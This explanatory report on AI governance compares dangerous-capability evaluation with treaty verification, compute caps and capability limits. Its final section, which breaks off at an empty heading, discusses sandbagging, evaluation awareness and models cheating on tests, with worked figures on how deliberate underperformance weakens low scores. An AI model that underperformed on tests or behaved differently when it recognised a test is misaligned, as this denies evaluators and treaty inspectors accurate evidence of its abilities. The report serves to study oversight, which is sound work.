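# Dangerous-Capability Testing and Treaty Verification as Different Technical Tasks in AI Governance

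## Measuring a model and checking a treaty

In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), a capability evaluation tests what a model can do, chiefly in dangerous fields such as cyberattack or weapons development. Treaty verification checks whether a party to an agreement keeps its obligations, which includes looking for activity the party has not declared. Several governments run AI institutes that specialize in capability evaluation. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). No body verifies an AI treaty, because states have not yet agreed on a binding limit that anyone could check.

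An evaluator starts with a model that a developer has handed over, usually willingly, whereas a treaty verifier starts with a state's account of its own activities and has to look for what is missing. Diplomats still tend to mention the two tasks together. In his speech to the UN Security Council on 24 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres asked for common methods of evaluating and verifying AI risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The tasks do overlap, since both need people who understand advanced models, and a treaty could easily require every powerful model to pass a test.

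### Models, chips and compute

A modern AI model consists of weights, a very large collection of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets or changes those numbers. Inference means running the finished model to produce answers. Anyone who has the weights can copy and run the model, so a foreign inspector who asks to see them is asking for some of the developer's most valuable property.

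Training and inference both run on specialised chips in data centres. The amount of calculation involved is called compute, and engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, and do useful work 40 per cent of the time, perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in ninety days. The workload of a set of chips is the job it is running, which may be training, inference or something unrelated, such as a weather simulation.

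Compute interests treaty designers because chips are bulky and have few uses besides AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares chips with the alternatives. Electrical power has many uses besides AI, while data and algorithms take up hardly any space, so accounting for either would require much more intrusive inspections. The paper considers only large-scale activity, defined as thousands of high-end chips working for several months. It adds that a threshold of hundreds of thousands might be more practical, since frontier projects were already close to that size in early 2025. It acknowledges that this restriction is a limitation, because it is not clear that a frontier model has to run at large scale to be dangerous.

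### The institutes and their Network

The British government opened the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal measurement agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick directed CAISI to develop guidelines and best practices for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry develop voluntary standards (NIST, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, 2026). This is a standards body's mandate and gives CAISI no authority over anyone else's data centres.

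Since November 2024 the institutes have also had a common forum, originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), a name that fits what the members do. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes its purpose as strengthening the science that underpins AI evaluation. The UK is coordinator for 2026. In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first best-practice document, for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not build. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026),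 the document covers how to define an objective, choose a benchmark, keep results comparable, improve elicitation, keep logs and track down faults. All of these subjects presuppose that the evaluator already has the right model to test.

China is not a member of the Network. Its own testing includes a safety benchmark that CAICT, a state research academy for information technology, launched in April 2024 and has updated regularly since. CAICT involves companies through a Chinese industry alliance, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. NIST says one aim of CAISI's work in the Network is to "counter authoritarian influence". A Chinese negotiator would hardly accept a body with that aim as a neutral inspector, and Washington would presumably feel the same about CAICT.

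None of these organisations is a treaty inspectorate. They can examine unreleased models mostly because developers agree to give them access. They cannot demand a declaration from a foreign state, enter its buildings or find it in breach of a treaty.

### How a capability evaluation runs

Suppose an institute wants to know whether a new model would help criminals break into company networks. It begins by describing the threat in what evaluators call a risk model, a theory of how the thing they measure could lead to harm. In this case, the theory might be that the new model could help an unskilled person find a software flaw, write code that exploits it, and carry out an intrusion they could not have managed alone. Participants in the Network's discussions did not agree that every evaluation needs a risk model, since some tests, such as public benchmarks, only measure performance. They did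 agree that evaluators should set their objective before they build anything. France's institute, INESIA, advises evaluators with limited resources to start by identifying who will use the result and which results would change that person's decision.

The institute then chooses an existing benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, or writes its own problems, such as practice networks with planted weaknesses. Singapore's institute has described how to test a whole AI system, in a realistic environment and with representative data, rather than the model alone. Network members agree that systems need testing but have not settled on the best way to do it.

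Models often show less than their full ability when simply asked a question, so evaluators use elicitation to draw out what a model can do. They reword prompts, adjust settings and supply scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps. How much elicitation they should do depends on whether they are assessing danger, which requires knowing the best performance anyone could get from the model, or everyday reliability, which requires knowing the performance an ordinary user would see.

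Evaluators score the model's outputs using fixed rules, a second language model or human judges. They also read transcripts, because a zero may mean that a tool crashed, and estimate the uncertainty in the score. If a model solves 30 out of 100 independent tasks, its measured success rate is 30 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 21 to 39 per cent. The interval covers only chance variation in which tasks were drawn. It does not account for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test, by the model itself or arranged by its developer) or evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is probably being tested). A score is therefore a lower bound on what the model could do with that much elicitation.

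Someone then has to explain what 30 per cent means outside the laboratory. The Network's members want evaluators who make claims about real-world impact to state their justifications and uncertainties explicitly, and to describe the main findings in words policymakers can follow. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible about methods, except for material that would help an attacker, such as test questions on biological weapons. The evaluator's role ends with the report. The developer or a government decides whether to release the model, delay it or strengthen its model safeguards (the built-in refusals and filters).

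### How treaty verification runs

Proposals for verifying an AI treaty draw on nuclear and chemical arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does the same for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Verification starts with a declaration, a party's own statement of what it holds or does. Baker and colleagues propose that AI companies and cloud providers declare which large clusters of chips they own and what they use them for. Because a declaration of use would contain model weights, training data, training code and usage records, companies would submit it only through technology that lets a verifier run agreed checks without taking the contents away. Declarations of ownership are less sensitive, and Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and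 the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

The verifier next checks whether the declaration is correct. For a data centre declared free of forbidden training, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) gives three possible methods: keeping logs of chip activity for a later audit, re-running some of that activity on hardware both sides trust, or classifying the workload from outside by signs such as power draw.

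A declaration can be accurate in every line and still leave out a building, so confirming its accuracy does not show that it is complete. Inspectors cannot rely on the inspected party's papers to find omissions. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, recalls that Iranian whistleblowers revealed Iran's secret nuclear programme before the IAEA carried out inspections and found a violation.

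Verification findings are never certain. A method's reliability depends on its detection probability (how often it catches a real violation) and its false-alarm rate (how often it wrongly flags lawful activity). Baker and colleagues mention 90 per cent confidence as a level that a verifier might accept. For ambiguous signs, they describe responses that escalate from a request for clarification to a focused investigation, then to more intrusive measures, and finally to a temporary pause of the suspect cluster or partial penalties. Refusal to cooperate can itself count as a sign of violation, as it can in nuclear inspection.

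The last step is referral to the parties. The IAEA has no power to punish, so it reports to the UN Security Council and to its member states, and the response is a political decision. In 2021 the OPCW suspended Syria's privileges for violating the chemical weapons treaty, but according to Wasil, stricter measures failed in the Security Council, where Russia, one of the five members with a veto, backed Syria.

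### Four claims to check

Baker and colleagues took a framework of the IAEA's as their starting point and reworked it for AI. They break verification into four subgoals, each of them a claim that the verifier has to establish:

- 1.A: the operator (whoever runs the data centre or the model) really did produce its declared models and outputs in the way it claims.
- 1.B: the declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require.
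- 2.A: the known data centres have no large use that the declarations leave out.
- 2.B: there are no hidden data centres, and no large scattered collections of chips, that could serve for a violation.

The division works because all large-scale use complies with the rules if every declared use complies and no large-scale use goes undeclared. Each half splits again because it can fail in two ways. A declaration may be false, or it may accurately describe something forbidden, such as training data that contains prohibited biological sequences. An undeclared job may run in a building the verifier knows about or in one it does not. The main method for detecting undeclared jobs in known buildings (2.A) is compute accounting, which adds up the verified uses of a set of chips to show that too little capacity is left for a violation.

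Capability evaluation serves mainly 1.B. If a treaty barred the release of any model above some level of skill at designing pathogens, someone would have to measure that skill, and the institutes' methods are the obvious ones to use. But 1.B depends on 1.A having already succeeded, since even a flawless test is useless if it is run on the wrong model. Baker and colleagues call writing good evaluations and verifying compliance "quite different problems" because a verifier might have perfect tests but no way to run them confidentially, or might not know about hidden models that should be tested.

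They also work out how the subgoals combine. A state that means to cheat will choose the route on which it is least likely to be caught, so the detection probability of the whole system is roughly that of its weakest part:

P(detection) ≈ min(p₁ₐ, p₁ᵦ, p₂ₐ, p₂ᵦ)

In a hypothetical case where a verifier would catch 90 per cent of violations under each of 1.A, 1.B and 2.A but only 20 per cent of hidden data centres, its overall detection probability would be about 20 per cent, and better capability tests would not raise it. The formula is an approximation, because a state might spread a violation over several subgoals in portions too small to notice. To guard against this, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each subgoal at half the threshold for the whole system. Not every agreement needs all four subgoals. Parties who only want to confirm a positive claim, such as that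 a certain quantity of compute went to a certain purpose, can drop or simplify some of them.

| | Capability evaluation | Treaty verification |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | What can this model do? | Is this party keeping its obligations, and is its declaration correct and complete? |
| Object examined | A known model, or a system built around it | Models, data, workloads, chips and data centres, declared or not |
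| Other party's interest | Usually cooperates, though it may hope for a mild result | May be hiding a violation; has real secrets to protect even if it is not |
| Cost of error | A miss lets a dangerous model out; a false alarm delays a harmless one | A miss puts the states that comply at a disadvantage; a false alarm accuses an innocent state and may wreck the agreement |
| Must a negative be shown? | Only for the model in hand, when the evaluator calls it safe enough | Yes, for all known data centres and for everywhere else |

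The last row needs a qualification, because an institute that clears a model also makes a negative claim, that the model lacks some dangerous ability. These are the institute's least reliable claims, for the same reasons that a score is only a lower bound on what a model can do. But the evaluator can return to the same model and try harder to find the ability, while a treaty verifier's negative claim covers a whole country, including places nobody has thought to look.

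Researchers disagree more about how much work remains than about whether AI verification is possible. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) made deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still concluded that states could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative advances in technology, although some would need major investment in new infrastructure. Baker and colleagues sketch six largely independent layers of verification, from security features in chips to whistleblower programmes, and concede that many of the technologies "have yet to be built or stress-tested". Technical work has since begun on parts of the problem, including *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), but large gaps remain. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement methods, acknowledges that it does not investigate active concealment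 enough, and it does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. A treaty verifier would face both problems, so for now the favourable conclusions apply only to proposed designs.

### Where diplomacy stands

By early December 2026 the leaders of the United States and China had discussed AI risk, but the two countries had made no binding commitments that an inspector could measure. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts their AI dialogue among the most important results of the Beijing summit in May 2026. In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). On 19 November Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen and agreed on what BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for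 AI at Third Summit* (2026) called "minimum guardrails". They differed on what that might involve. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

The most specific result came from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The promise would also be hard to verify. None of the four subgoals covers it, because whether an officer really weighed a decision or merely pressed a button is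 not a property of a model, its data or its code.

In September, UN Secretary-General Guterres warned that isolated, voluntary pauses in AI development that nobody can verify would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* cites an interview in which US Vice President JD Vance raised a related concern. When asked about a pause, he said he did not know, partly because China might not pause as well.

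On 23 November, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres called on states to begin talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. He wants it within a year, with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), though he leaves office at the end of December. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists the framework's contents, including shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. Most of this resembles the institutes' work. The transparency requirements come closest to a treaty declaration, but the list includes no search for things a state has failed to declare.

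The next day, the Safe AI Forum published a more direct treatment of the US–China problem, written by a team of twelve that includes Chinese and Western researchers. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that verification could help the two countries cooperate on a wider range of risks, because each could be more confident that the other was upholding its commitments. It draws on past cooperation, then addresses a step that the summit statements skipped, turning broad governance goals into concrete, checkable claims. It proposes three complementary approaches to checking those claims: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. These approaches are distinguished by how something is shown, whereas Baker and colleagues divide the problem by what has to be shown. The paper does not offer a draft treaty. It says that the mechanisms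 vary in maturity and that acceptable arrangements will take further research, testing and engagement with public authorities and industry. It also calls for the research itself to be organised so that both countries can trust it.

Others would involve the institutes directly in verification. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI developers, through international coordination. IFP, a Washington think tank, took up their appeal. Among many recommendations, it proposed that the United States use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes work together on the technical capacity for verification. Those institutes have so far had no mandate for verification.

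## Treaty design and the choice between capability limits and compute limits

Whether the AI institutes could help verify a treaty depends on what the treaty limits. Verifying a limit on the compute used to train a model requires people who can count chips, read data-centre logs and trace hardware through customs, while verifying a limit on capabilities requires evaluators and a copy of the model they can test. Most published proposals start from compute, although some of their authors would rather limit capabilities if they knew how.

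### Four kinds of rule

A cap on training compute forbids any training run that uses more than an agreed number of operations. A state that exceeds the cap has broken the treaty even if the resulting model is useless. The operator can calculate the total, and so can a cloud company that rents out the chips, if it keeps good records. A foreign inspector has to monitor the chips or check the operator's records against them. Satellite images and electricity use may reveal a large data centre, but they give little indication of which job it is running.

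A capability ban prohibits any model that can do a specified thing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the industry's own definition of such a threshold as a capability at which a model, without mitigation, may pose an unacceptable risk to society. Its example is a system that gives clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. A violation is a property of the finished model, and only someone who can run the model and is skilled at elicitation can observe it. Even the developer may not know it is in breach until its staff run the test.

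A treaty could require testing for any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. Large training runs would remain legal as long as the developer reported them and submitted the model for testing. A state could break this rule by hiding a large run or by continuing after a bad test result. Monitoring the chips could expose a hidden run, and the test would reveal the other violation if the testers had the right model.

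Limits on chips or facilities restrict what a state may possess. The most detailed example is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It would ban the development of AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until someone can do it safely. Among other things, it would require every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to be in a declared and monitored facility. Keeping a larger cluster anywhere else would be a violation even if nobody switched it on. Chip makers, customs officers and intelligence agencies could all supply evidence, and an inspector could confirm or rule out a violation by counting the chips on site.

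*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) compares the work that several of these rules would require. It proposes locating chips by tracking them from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow and distributed training lets several small sites share one large run. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Showing that known chips are not performing a large training run is harder, and many of the methods for it still need years of development. Checking another country's evaluation is a different task, in which the verifier must confirm that it has the right model, protect both sides' secrets, and use a test that measures what it is supposed to measure.

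### How long a forbidden run takes

The height of a compute cap determines how much time inspectors have. The 10,000 chips of the earlier example, at the same speed and 40 per cent use, deliver

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second.

At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Run time scales with compute, so inspectors would have about 290 days to notice a violation by a cluster of this size if the cap were 10^26 FLOP, but less than three days if it were 10^24.

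The MIRI draft sets a cap of 10^24 FLOP and has each party update its chip register every 90 days. Ten thousand chips could complete about thirty forbidden runs between two updates. Occasional visits would be nearly useless for detecting such short runs, which is presumably one reason Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuing physical access to declared sites.

Small clusters are hard to find, but they are also slow. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and about twice as many in a coarser 8-bit format. The largest cluster that a state may leave undeclared has 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster, working in the 8-bit format at 50 per cent utilisation, would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the main threshold of 10^24, which makes a secret run of that size impractical on it.

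The draft sets a second, lower cap on post-training, which is further training of an existing model. For models that predate the treaty, this cap is 10^23. By the same arithmetic, 16 chips would reach it in 73 days. A violator could therefore break the post-training rule with chips that the treaty does not require anyone to declare.

### The figures in laws and draft treaties

According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the first compute threshold in American policy was in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked on taking office. The order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The thresholds now in force in Europe and California also select models for scrutiny but do not prohibit training runs.

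*Article 51* of the EU AI Act is mainly a capability rule. It places a general-purpose model in the "systemic risk" class if the model has high-impact capabilities, which regulators can establish with benchmarks and other technical tools. As a shortcut, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. The European Commission can also classify a model by its own decision, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

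The European threshold is already out of date. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany were pressing for a higher one in mid-2025 to spare their own companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also favoured a revision. The following spring, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months, and the Commission had still not committed to an update. The Commission can amend the figure in the Act without new legislation, but had not done so by September 2026.

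California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Companies that train such models design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a way of gathering evidence for later policy and says it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The phrase in the paper's title comes from nuclear arms control, but a state government checking companies within its own jurisdiction has powers that no foreign inspector would have.

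Draft treaties mostly set lower compute limits, because their purpose is to stop or control training. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes a global moratorium on dangerous AI development that borrows principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares this proposal with several others. One of them, by Tolga Bilge, sets two limits. Only a joint international laboratory could develop models above the lower limit, and nobody could develop models above the higher one.

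| Text | Threshold (FLOP) | Effect of crossing it | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Disclosure and incident reporting | 290 days |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk | 29 days |
| Bilge's draft, upper step | 2.5 × 10^25 | Prohibition | 72 days |
| Bilge's draft, lower step | 10^23 | Joint laboratory only | 7 hours |
| MIRI draft, strict threshold | 10^24 | Prohibition | 2.9 days |
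| MIRI draft, post-training of older models | 10^23 | Prohibition | 7 hours |
| MIRI draft, monitored threshold | 10^22 | Prior approval and monitoring | 42 minutes |
| Miotti and Wasil's draft | 10^21 | International regulation | 4 minutes |

The strict threshold in the MIRI draft was already below the state of the art when the draft appeared. Scher and colleagues put the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in August 2025, at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and they count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 by mid-2025. A run at the threshold would cost around a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. For a run between the two main thresholds, a developer would have to hand over its training code and data for supervised review, use only techniques from an approved list, and wait for written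 permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site.

### The case for counting compute

Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit what models can do. They chose to limit compute instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. An engineer can estimate in advance how much compute a training run will use, so an inspector can object before there is a dangerous model to steal or copy. Developers are also unlikely to cross a compute threshold by accident, as they might with a capability threshold.

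A numerical limit also leaves less room for argument than a phrase such as "dangerous capability". Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Measurement error near a numerical limit can still cause disputes, but both sides know which quantity is in question.

Counting operations is complicated, though. Researchers disagree about whether the total should include post-training and inference. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), companies do not necessarily track the exact compute that goes into their own models. The number format also affects the count, since the same chip performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Under the MIRI draft, the total is either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations,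 whichever is higher. A treaty would need many such definitions, and lawyers could search each one for a way around the cap.

### Whether compute still predicts capability

Compute remains a good guide to the best performance developers can achieve, but not to how any one model will perform. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares pretrained models with the best results anyone obtained after post-training. Larger pretrained models often scored worse than smaller ones, but the best score after post-training rose consistently with compute. This is encouraging for a compute cap, which is meant to limit the best achievable performance. However, only one of the factors underlying the benchmark scores rose clearly with compute. If a dangerous skill depends mainly on another factor, such as specialised data, a cap could fail to limit it.

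The ceiling also moves. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models the relationship as

C = k log F + b,

where C is capability, F is training compute, k measures how strongly capability responds to compute, and b reflects the quality of the training recipe. The study estimates k within families of models that share a recipe and then tracks how b changes over time. A compute cap fixes F and leaves b free. Rearranged, the equation becomes log F = (C − b)/k, so the compute needed for a given capability falls whenever the recipe improves.

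Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After 4.2 years at that rate, a cap of 10^24 would permit a model as capable as one that needed 10^26 at signing. To hold capability steady, the parties would have to lower the cap to about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two. According to MIRI, newer data suggest a much faster decline. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, by one estimate.

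The cluster that inspectors have to find shrinks at the same pace. A project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years and 100 in a little over four, if the run lasts equally long. Scher and colleagues expect that finding a data centre with 10,000 chips would be fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 chips, and think that finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. Verification methods that work perfectly in the first year could therefore fail by the fifth.

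Miotti and Wasil propose an annual meeting in Geneva to revise their threshold, and some researchers have suggested revisions every couple of months. The European dispute shows how hard revision may be, even for a body that can change the number by itself. In that dispute, governments worried about the burden on companies want to raise the threshold because more models now exceed it, whereas a treaty meant to prevent a fixed level of danger would have to lower its threshold over time.

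Developers can also gain capability in ways that add little to the training compute total. In distillation, they train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which gives it much of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models from its main analysis to give a clearer picture of the frontier, but a verifier would have to include them. Under a worldwide cap, nobody could lawfully train a new, larger model to distill from, but the dozens of models that already exceed 10^24 FLOP would remain, and many of them have public weights.

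A developer can also gain capability without training a bigger model, by letting a smaller one reason for longer or make many attempts. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) adopts the hypothesis that performance stays the same when training compute doubles and inference compute halves. If this held over a wide enough range, a permitted model trained with 10^24 FLOP would match a prohibited one trained with 10^26 if it used a hundred times more inference compute per task. The substitution probably has limits, and it is expensive for anyone who serves millions of customers, but a state that wanted only a few hundred excellent answers about weapons might accept the expense.

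*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests a combined measure, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. This describes capability better than training compute alone, but a treaty that used it would lose much of what made compute attractive as a limit. Inference happens after training and varies from one task to the next, so nobody could calculate the total in advance. Chips running this inference would also be doing the same kind of work as chips that lawfully serve customers.

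These weaknesses explain why the MIRI draft bans some research as well as large training runs. Scher and colleagues dislike the research ban but consider it unavoidable, since a compute cap alone would not stop algorithms from improving. They estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to contribute to such research, and they would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to check what those people are doing. The treaty would therefore also depend on knowing what researchers are working on, which is far harder to verify than compute.

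### The case for limiting capability

A capability limit avoids most of these problems. If the treaty forbids models that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, it covers any model that can do so, regardless of how few operations went into it or whether the ability came from a new algorithm, distillation or long reasoning. The limit would also allow a very large model that posed no danger.

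The main defect of a capability limit is timing, because testing requires a model, and once the model exists its owner can copy the weights and move them. A violator that fails the test may already have what the treaty was supposed to deny it. Developers can reduce this problem by testing partly trained versions, but someone still has to know that the training is happening.

A test score is only a lower bound on what a model can do. A high score can prove that the model has the forbidden ability, but a low score cannot rule it out, because the model might score higher with more elicitation or if it stopped sandbagging. Scholefield and colleagues point out that small changes to a prompt can shift results considerably, and they cite UK AISI's statement that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. According to MIRI, AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test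 them in 2026.

High scores can also be disputed. Scholefield and colleagues report researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that answers biology questions well may not be able to help a non-expert build a weapon. He prefers tests whose results would persuade policymakers without much interpretation, such as a randomised trial comparing novices with and without access to the model. In a treaty dispute, the accused state could use his argument to dismiss a high score, while its accuser could dismiss a low score because testing only establishes a lower bound on what a model can do.

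Reversing the burden of proof would help in principle. Miotti and Wasil have argued elsewhere that developers should supply positive evidence of safety, as companies in other dangerous industries do. Ideally, developers would show that they understand how their systems reach conclusions, but Miotti and Wasil accept that nobody can do this yet and that broader risk assessments would have to be used instead. The European law does not need an exact capability line because the Commission may use its judgement, but the United States and China would be very unlikely to give each other, or a joint inspectorate, the same discretion over their best models.

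### A compute trigger with a capability test

Scholefield and colleagues try to use each measure where it is strongest. Their conditional AI safety treaty uses compute as an initial filter. Developers may lawfully cross the compute threshold, but those that do must undergo audits. These include evaluations during development by AI institutes or other public bodies, which would have access to at least some of the model's inner workings. If the institutes find the risk unacceptable, the states must ensure that development stops. The institutes could also demand a safety case, a structured argument that the risks stay below agreed levels. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management.

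The treaty would ideally cover both civilian and military models and, according to the proposal, must include the United States and China to be effective. Unlike Bilge's, the proposal makes no exception for an international laboratory. It also gives no figure for the trigger, leaving the institutes to set and revise it, decide what counts towards it and perhaps add other measures.

The institutes' present skills matter most under this design, but their role would change from advising developers, who may ignore their reports, to making judgements that can halt a national project. Since some institutes may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from their own countries, each would also have to accept the others' results. China has no official institute, although researchers have identified five Chinese organisations that together perform similar functions. The US government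 would have to trust these organisations' verdict on a Chinese military model, and the Chinese government would have to trust CAISI's verdict on an American one.

The evaluations also begin only after someone establishes that a training run has crossed the trigger. Scholefield and colleagues rely for this on reports from cloud companies, customs and financial data, remote sensing, features built into chips, and inspections, none of which is part of a capability evaluation. If a state hides the run or divides it among several sites, the institutes never receive the model. A distilled model may stay below the trigger without any concealment. Lowering the trigger would catch more of these cases, but it would also send the institutes many harmless models to test.

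Several proposals from the second half of 2026 share this dependence on compute. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as control over when developers create AIs above a specified capability level, so its goal is a capability limit with a date attached. But Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every restriction on the inputs to AI research needs a verified account of how companies use their chips. Even rules that aren't about compute, such as a delay before a company uses a new model internally, need one because a company could break them on chips that nobody was effectively monitoring.

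Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose using such an account to limit the share of a company's compute that goes to improving capabilities. In their example, the share falls from 66 per cent to 20 per cent. They judge that the basic auditing method would not withstand determined cheating, but argue that additional measures could hold the error to about 6 per cent. Counting chips would not be enough to enforce this limit, because an auditor would also have to examine a training job and decide whether it was capabilities research, which requires understanding how developers build models.

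## Experiments on capability tests that someone wants to falsify

Once a treaty limits what models can do, a test score may be used as evidence in a dispute, and some parties would benefit if it were wrong. A state whose model has a forbidden skill wants a low score, as does the developer, which might otherwise have to withdraw the model. A rival state that wants a reason to leave the treaty might prefer a high score. The model can also distort the result, because current models often recognise tests and sometimes cheat on them.

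### What a success and a failure prove

A test score is only a lower bound on ability, so one genuine success can support an accusation that a state has broken a capability ban, even if the model fails later tests. Showing that the state has complied requires evidence that the model lacks the skill, which is much harder to get.

Part of the difficulty is that a test can miss a capability if the evaluator makes too few attempts. UK AISI has a test called Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. No model had solved it until a newer version of Claude Mythos, made by the American company Anthropic, did so in 3 out of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. If the true success rate is 30 per cent, a single attempt has a 70 per cent chance of failing, five attempts have a 17 per cent chance of all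 failing, and ten have a 3 per cent chance. The earlier version of Mythos had failed the simulation, and *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* describes a substantial gap in ability between the version UK AISI first reviewed and the final one.

Evaluators can also run out of hard tasks. In June 2026 METR (2026), a research organisation that tests models before release, ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper bound on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not set the bound. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgement partly on past trends and some information from Anthropic.

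Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, makes a low score even weaker evidence that a model lacks a skill. In a hypothetical example, an inspector thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack a forbidden skill, and models without the skill always fail the test. If the test detects the skill in 95 per cent of the models that have it, a failure lowers the probability that the model has the skill from 50 per cent to about 5 per cent. If sandbagging cuts the detection rate to 50 per cent, a failure lowers the probability only to about 33 per cent. In both cases, a success would prove that the model has the skill.

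### The audit game

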